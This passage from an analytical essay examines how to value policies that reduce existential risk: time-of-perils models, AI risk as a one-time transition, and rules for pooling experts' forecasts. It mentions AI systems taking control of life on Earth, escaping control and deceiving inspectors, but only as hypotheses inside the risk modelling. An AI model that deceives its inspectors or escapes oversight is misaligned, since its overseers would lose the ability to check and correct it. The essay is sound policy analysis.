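Someone who thinks the risk is high this century can still expect it to be low over the next thousand centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a *time of perils*, in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit how it uses that power. On this view, if humanity gets through this period, the risk falls to a low level and stays there, so surviving the present century is worth far more than v/r.

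Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries including this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk afterwards is r₂ per century. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − r₂)/r₂ when it begins. Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. In the part after it, f × r is the absolute reduction, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The next table gives the value of a 10% cut when r is 20%. The figures for a single dangerous century come from the formula, and the others are Thorstad's.

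| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The cut is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

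The length of the dangerous period also determines how the baseline risk affects the value of a reduction. With one dangerous century, surviving it is worth v + S, or v/r₂, so an absolute reduction d is worth d × v/r₂ whatever this century's risk is. With several dangerous centuries, the later risks lower the value of each percentage point, and a relative reduction is worth most when the risk is about 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. If there are five, a 10% relative reduction is worth more at a baseline of 20% than at 5% or 50%.

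Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils could give risk reduction astronomical value, but he finds the arguments for expecting one weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord suggests that it might acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody explains how these would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. A united world would care about everyone's survival, but several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting would raise the stakes for them by a factor of 20 at most. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1%, the top row of the table would apply.

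In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, a society divides its workers and research between consumption and safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the best policy moves resources into safety. Existential risk can rise at first and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave a global problem to the others.

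Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to take control of all life on Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

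These objections leave the time of perils unproven, but they don't show that it is very unlikely. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% for ever and gives a 10% chance to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1%. For her, a 10% cut is worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 20v, or about 2.1v, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely scenario. The gain is equivalent to about two extra centuries, which is not astronomical but is 21 times the simple model's answer. Even a 0.5% chance of that scenario would double the simple model's answer.

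### If AI risk is a single transition

Thorstad leaves aside the most important argument for AI policy, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that can manage the other risks. He mentions this in a footnote and says that the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper.

Someone who expects a single transition has reason to reject the premise of constant risk. On this view, the danger comes when AI systems first become able to take control from humans. Humanity either keeps control or loses it, and a 20% risk of losing it does not return every century. Only the other risks continue. If AI risk is confined to this century, and other independent risks add up to q in every century including this one, then surviving this century is worth v/q, and

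value of lowering AI risk by d = d × (1 − q) × v/q.

The AI baseline does not appear in this formula, so someone who puts AI risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 2% should value a percentage point of reduction equally if they agree about q. The value depends heavily on q, however. Removing 5 percentage points of AI risk is worth 0.95v if other risks are 5% per century, and about 50v if they are 0.1%. Anyone who includes the long-term future in the value of an AI policy therefore needs to estimate the risks that would remain if AI went well.

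A single transition is a strong assumption. Developers may go on building more capable systems, each of which could escape control. AI risk would then recur, and Thorstad's model of constant risk would be closer to the truth. AI that stays under control could still help people design weapons, which would make q higher than it would be without AI. It might also detect pandemics early, which would make q lower. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 contains no information about which of these will happen.

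Such a forecast can also make postponing a catastrophe look like preventing it. Suppose a ban on advanced AI delays the transition until the next century without making it any safer. The risk of AI catastrophe this century falls from 20% to zero, which looks like a reduction of 20 pp. If the risk after the transition is 0.1% per century, eliminating the 20% risk would be worth about 200v, but postponing it is worth only about 0.2v, because the delay protects only the present century. The ban would be worth more if people used the extra time to make AI safer, but that added value depends on how much they lower the risk of the transition, whenever it happens.

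The next table compares what the licensing scheme is worth to each expert under different assumptions. It treats AI as the only source of existential risk during the dangerous centuries. The scheme works for one century in every row but the third.

| Assumption | Worried expert (20% to 15%) | Sceptic (0.12% to 0.09%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for ever | 0.25v | 0.25v |
| Same risk for ever, with linear growth in value | 1.25v | 208v |
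| Same risk for ever, with a permanent scheme | 1.7v | 278v |
| One dangerous century, then 0.1% | 50v | 0.3v |
| Five dangerous centuries, then 0.1% | 21v | 0.3v |

If the risk never changes and the scheme lasts a century, the relative reduction in total existential risk is enough to value the scheme. If only one century is dangerous, the absolute reduction is the right measure, and the experts' full 167-fold disagreement reappears. In the other rows, neither measure is enough without the baseline. With growth or a permanent scheme, the sceptic should value the policy 167 times as highly as the worried expert, because he expects humanity to survive long enough to benefit.

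The absolute reduction seems the better default for AI. There is little reason to assume that AI risk will stay constant forever, even if the transition takes several centuries, and a modest chance that the danger is brief accounts for most of a reduction's average value across the possibilities. Governments that count only people alive today have a simpler reason to use the absolute reduction. Most of those people will be dead by 2100, so the risks of later centuries barely affect how much they could lose. Thorstad agrees that his argument does little to challenge policies that are worth their cost for the present generation alone.

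## Combining estimates from experts who disagree about the baseline

A cost-benefit calculation needs one absolute reduction, but a government that consults a panel gets many, from people whose baselines can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Multiplying the panel's typical baseline by its typical relative reduction gives a single figure, but it can be very different from the absolute reductions the panel's members expect.

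### Medians that do not multiply

In the nuclear study, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 5%. The median expert also thought that a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs would remove 9% of that risk. Multiplying the two gives 0.45 percentage points, but Williams and colleagues report a median absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which is 45 times smaller.

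Both numbers are correct. They differ because a different expert gives the median answer to each question. A panel of five invented experts with the same three medians illustrates this.

| Expert | Baseline | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 pp |
| B | 1% | 0% | 0 pp |
| C | 5% | 0% | 0 pp |
| D | 10% | 9% | 0.9 pp |
| E | 20% | 20% | 4 pp |
| Median | 5% | 9% | 0.01 pp |

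C gives the median baseline but expects the treaty not to reduce the risk. D gives the median relative reduction, and A, who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, gives the median absolute reduction.

In the real study, about 40 of the 95 experts whose risk ratios could be calculated expected the treaty to make no difference. Two more had baselines of zero, so the treaty had no risk to remove. The median absolute reduction is therefore about the seventh smallest of the 55 positive answers. People who expect a treaty to help seldom say it would remove less than a few percent of the risk, so even the low positive relative reductions are near 9%. The low positive absolute reductions can be tiny, because some of these people have tiny baselines.

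The same thing happened with the other policies, and the error grew with the share of experts who expected no reduction. The second and third columns of numbers in the next table are in percentage points.

| Policy | Experts who expected no reduction | Median baseline × median relative reduction (calculated) | Median absolute reduction | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 7% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
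| Crisis communications network | 11% | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Failsafe reviews | 22% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rules on AI in nuclear command | 22% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| End of president's sole authority | 36% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Test ban | 39% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| End of production for bombs | 42% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 45 |

The median of 0.01 pp is also a poor guide to the treaty's expected benefit. A quarter of the experts thought the treaty would reduce the risk by 2 pp or more, and none of the 95 thought it would raise it. The mean absolute reduction must therefore be at least 0.5 pp, or 50 times the median.

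### Means that do not multiply either

Suppose the worried expert, whose baseline is 20%, thinks a policy would remove 5% of the risk, and the sceptic, whose baseline is 0.12%, thinks it would remove 50%. Their absolute reductions are 1 pp and 0.06 pp, with a mean of 0.53 pp. Multiplying their mean baseline (10.06%) by their mean relative reduction (27.5%) instead gives 2.77 pp, more than five times the correct mean.

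The exact relationship is

mean(A) = mean(B) × mean(r) + Cov(B, r),

where the *covariance*, Cov(B, r), is the average across the panel of (B − mean B) × (r − mean r). It is negative when people with higher baselines expect smaller relative reductions. Here it is −2.24 pp, which accounts for the whole error.

If the two experts swapped relative reductions, so that the worried one expected 50% and the sceptic 5%, the covariance would be +2.24 pp and the mean absolute reduction would be 5.0 pp. The mean baseline and the mean relative reduction would not change. Readers given only those two averages therefore could not tell whether the mean absolute reduction was half a percentage point or five.

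The single relative reduction to apply to the mean baseline is the mean absolute reduction divided by that baseline, which is 0.53/10.06, or 5.3%. This is an average of the experts' relative reductions weighted by their baselines, so the worried expert gets 99.4% of the weight.

A single forecaster can make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI systems will or will not learn to deceive inspectors. If they do, she puts the baseline at 40% and thinks licensing would remove a tenth of the risk. If they don't, she puts it at 4% and thinks licensing would remove half. Licensing would then remove 4 pp in the first case and 2 pp in the second, for an average of 3 pp, or 13.6% of her expected baseline of 22%. Multiplying that baseline by her average relative reduction of 30% would give 6.6 pp, more than twice the correct figure. Yet if an interviewer asked her what share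 of the risk licensing removes, she might well say 30%.

### Three pooling rules

It is safest to calculate each expert's absolute reduction before summarising, but the analyst still has to choose a summary. Suppose five experts agree that a policy costing $10 trillion would remove a tenth of the risk, and their baselines are 0.01%, 0.12%, 1%, 5% and 20%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $8,000 trillion, as assumed earlier, the policy breaks even at a baseline of 1.25%.

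The policy looks worthwhile at the *arithmetic mean* of the baselines, 5.2%, but not at the *median*, 1%. The *geometric mean* of five numbers is the fifth root of their product. Forecasters usually apply it to the odds and convert the result back to a probability, which keeps the pooled chances of catastrophe and survival adding up to 100%. This gives 0.69%, at which the policy again does not look worthwhile. The next table shows how each rule responds when one expert changes their mind.

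| Pooling rule | Pooled baseline | If the highest expert moves from 20% to 40% | If the lowest moves from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.69% | 0.84% | 0.28% |

The argument for the arithmetic mean is that expected benefits are proportional to probabilities. If a minister thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which, she should give each a one-in-five chance, which makes her own probability the average of theirs. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while pooling the odds gives 3.2%. With arithmetic means, the mean probability without a policy minus the mean probability with it also always equals the mean of the experts' individual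 absolute reductions.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that an extreme forecast contains information. An expert who says 0.0001% is claiming much stronger evidence than one who says 0.01%, but the arithmetic mean hardly changes whichever number the expert gives. On political and economic questions that are resolved soon, taking the geometric mean of the odds has often been slightly more accurate than averaging the probabilities.

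The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. If a warning sign doubles the odds of catastrophe for both the worried expert and the sceptic, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, the pooled probability is 18.3% if the analyst averages first and 16.8% if the experts update first. These two figures would match if the analyst also gave more weight to the expert who thought the warning sign more likely, but a simple average does not do that.

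If experts' probabilities, rather than their odds, are combined using geometric means, the combined baseline times the combined relative reduction equals the combined absolute reduction. For the two experts who expected reductions of 5% and 50%, the geometric mean of the baselines is 1.55% and that of the relative reductions is 15.8%. Their product, 0.245 pp, is the geometric mean of the two absolute reductions. But this is less than half of the expected reduction for someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so the method can't be used for the treaty that 42% of the nuclear experts thought useless.

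The median protects against respondents who exaggerate, misread the question or write 2% when they mean "very unlikely". It has also done well in practice, at least on short-term questions. But it ignores the size of every answer except the middle one. If 60% of a panel thinks a policy does nothing and 40% thinks it removes 10 pp, the median reduction is zero and the mean is 4 pp.

The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they have weighed roughly the same evidence and differ because of noise and judgement, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a sensible summary. If they start from incompatible assumptions about how the world works, only one set of assumptions can be right, and the arithmetic mean is better. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration seem to have disagreed in the second way. A decision-maker could therefore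 take the median within each group and average the two medians, weighting each by how likely she thinks that group is to be right.

She can also calculate the minimum weight on the worried group that would justify the policy. With baselines of 20% and 0.12%, the $10 trillion policy is worthwhile if she gives the worried group at least a 5.7% chance of being right. Deciding whether that chance is above or below 5.7% may be easier than choosing an exact weight. A $100 billion policy with the same effect breaks even at a baseline of 0.0125%, so it is worthwhile on either group's estimate and she doesn't need to weight them.

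### How the highest baselines decide

An equally weighted average of the two groups comes almost entirely from the worried group, whose 20% makes up 99.4% of the sum. If every sceptic lowered their estimate from 0.12% to zero, the average would fall only from 10.06% to 10%. In a panel of 99 people at 0.12% and one at 99%, the mean is 1.1%, and one person's estimate accounts for 89% of it.

The experts with the highest baselines can also determine which policy ranks first. Suppose the worried expert thinks inspections would remove 5% of the risk and a reporting rule 6%, while the sceptic thinks inspections would remove 50% and the reporting rule 10%. The mean absolute reduction is 0.53 pp for inspections and 0.61 pp for the reporting rule, so the reporting rule ranks first even though the worried expert only slightly prefers it and the sceptic strongly prefers inspections.

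This can be the correct result. Both policies matter only in worlds where a catastrophe would otherwise occur. If the sceptic is right, such worlds are rare, and his opinion about what works in them should have little effect on the choice. But the rule gives just as much influence to a high baseline given carelessly or insincerely. Someone who wants a policy adopted can nearly double the panel's mean by saying 40% instead of 20%, and no answer from the sceptic can offset that. An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean should at least also report it without the highest few forecasts.

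### Weighting by track record

Past accuracy seems to give little reason to weight one group's estimates more heavily than another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

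More importantly for the weights, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not systematically more or less worried than the rest. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Using the participants' median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than an analyst could gain by choosing between experts and superforecasters.

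Using only the questions about AI would favour the experts. On average, they gave a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. For the gold medal at the Olympiad, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

One surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, explains all four results. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they multiply the odds that the experts are the better guides by about three. If they were independent, they would multiply those odds by 65. With equal weights, the average of the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, is 1.7%. Weighting by those odds would raise it to 2.3% with the factor of three and to only 3% with the factor of 65. Skill at predicting benchmark scores also may not carry over to predicting whether AI systems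 will kill everyone.

When researchers cannot wait to see whether forecasts come true, they sometimes score people on how well they predict one another's forecasts. In the nuclear study, the third of experts who were worst at guessing the expert median for catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, while the best third gave 2%. Weighting experts by this score would sharply lower the group's baseline. However, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts about nearer events, such as whether Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, so weighting by that score would raise the baseline.

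Neither score was significantly correlated with how effective people thought the policies were. The choice of weights could therefore change the nuclear panel's absolute reductions substantially while leaving its relative reductions roughly the same.

The next large batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people reviewed, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, giving every expert in a group equal weight is hard to improve on.

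### The objection that no pooling rule helps

All of these rules assume that the individual probabilities contain some information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities contain too little to justify a policy. They say a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

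One way to support a baseline estimate is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do. The proposed comparisons for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from giant asteroids. They can do this because small impacts are common and physics relates an asteroid's size to its frequency and damage. No comparable theory covers technology and governments.

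Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't, in practice, reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even when the true figure is one in a million. On everyday questions, the two have almost identical records. By their calculation, telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. But a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the first rule, so a cautious person who is unsure has a reason to lean high.

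Pooling will not remove such a habit if most of the panel shares it. If nobody gives an estimate below 1%, the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean are all at least 1%. The $100 billion policy, which breaks even at 0.0125%, then looks worthwhile to everyone, even if the true risk is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict the development of AI.

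A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also do well if the risk is high. This seems right, because a rule that considers only how policies perform at negligible risk has in effect chosen a baseline near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle about legitimate government, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

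Another comment claimed that AI risk has no well-defined baseline, a problem that would affect every measure in the debate. Analysts of climate change can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but a world where AI advances and nobody works on safety is hard to imagine, partly because customers want systems that do as they are told and companies make them controllable for that reason. For a specific policy, though, the baseline only has to leave out that policy. A forecaster can suppose that governments never pass a licensing law and still expect companies to test their products.

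Williams and colleagues argue that probabilities are better expressed in numbers than in words. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at 30%, then described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers thought "a real possibility" meant anything from 20% to 80%. Williams and colleagues accept that numbers can suggest more certainty than anyone has. Their argument shows that a forecaster who has a probability in mind should state it, but not whether a government should believe it, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

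### Describing uncertainty without a single probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to separate what experts believe from what they don't know. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might say the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, since a third of the faces she has seen have one. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so her *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Only two faces definitely lack one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures her ignorance.

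For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe (Belief), evidence against it and ignorance. The stated probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Someone with 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance has a probability of 25%. Someone with 0.05% for, 49.95% against and 50% ignorance has a probability of 0.1%. The concerned and sceptical groups had median probabilities of 25% and 0.1% at the start of the 2023 collaboration. Despite this 250-fold gap, they could in principle have had the same Belief and disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this, because the groups' reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs.

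The method has its own problems with pooling. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Experts on AI have also mostly read the same papers, so treating them as independent would count the same evidence repeatedly. For that case, Lohn recommends an extension of the geometric pooling described above. He acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability.

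The method also doesn't always show whether a government should adopt a policy. For the person with 99.8% ignorance, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85%. If those are treated as the limits on her baseline (which Lohn says is not always appropriate), the $100 billion policy is worth its cost, since even 0.05% is above its break-even baseline of 0.0125%. The $10 trillion policy breaks even at 1.25%, which is well inside the range, so the method can't settle whether it is worth its cost. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

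Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This works well for contingency plans, which are cheap, but helps less in deciding how much to spend. They also recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies, because a minister can't tell from a bare 20% whether anything she does would alter it. Answering that question again requires estimates of the probabilities with and without the policy.

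### Whether relative reductions escape the objection

Publishing only relative reductions would not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Researchers can test parts of a relative reduction, such as how often an inspection catches a dangerous system. But although a relative reduction in total risk does not depend on the size of the baseline, it does depend on each pathway's share of it, and these shares are ratios of probabilities that have no track record or theory behind them. The two experts who agreed about how well DNA screening works disagreed fifteenfold about its effect on total risk because they disagreed about these shares.

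Any decision based on a relative reduction in risk still depends on the baseline. Spending $10 trillion on a policy that removes a quarter of the risk makes sense only if the baseline is above 0.5%. A minister who approves the policy therefore implies that the baseline is above that level, and one who rejects it implies that it is below, even if neither has stated a baseline. Leaving it out prevents the public from seeing an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify.

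Relative reductions avoid the objection when the choice is between equally expensive policies against the same risk, or when a policy's ordinary benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks, justify its cost without counting any reduction in extinction risk. In other cases, publishing a relative reduction alone merely hides the baseline.

### What a study should publish

A study of how policies affect the probability of AI catastrophe would let readers check most of these problems if it published:

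- each respondent's probability of catastrophe if governments do not adopt the policy and if they do, with the exact outcome and date, and an instruction to count only what the policy causes;
- the probability that each respondent gives to adoption, so that readers can convert an unconditional forecast into a baseline;
- the absolute and relative reductions for each person, calculated before any averaging;
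- the mean and median of both measures, the mean absolute reduction divided by the mean baseline, and the number of people who expected no effect, expected harm or gave a baseline of zero;
- the relative reductions split by baseline, for example below 1%, from 1% to 10% and above 10%;
- each respondent's view of the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe, as Lohn suggests.

Williams and colleagues come close to this for two of their policies, the crisis network and the failsafe reviews, by plotting every participant's forecast as an arrow from the probability without the policy to the probability with it. But their main tables summarise the relative and absolute reductions separately, so they don't show whether experts with high baselines expected a larger or smaller reduction from a treaty than the others did.

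Splitting the answers by baseline would show whether relative reductions vary with the baseline. If they averaged 30% among people with baselines below 1% and 10% among people with baselines above 10%, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying the average baseline by the average relative reduction would overstate the average absolute reduction. Only 37 superforecasters judged the nuclear policies, so a similar group split into three bands would have about a dozen people in each, too few for firm conclusions. Researchers could combine several small studies if each released its individual answers, with names removed and unusual details blurred so that well-known experts are not recognisable. Readers who rejected one study's pooling rule could then apply another.
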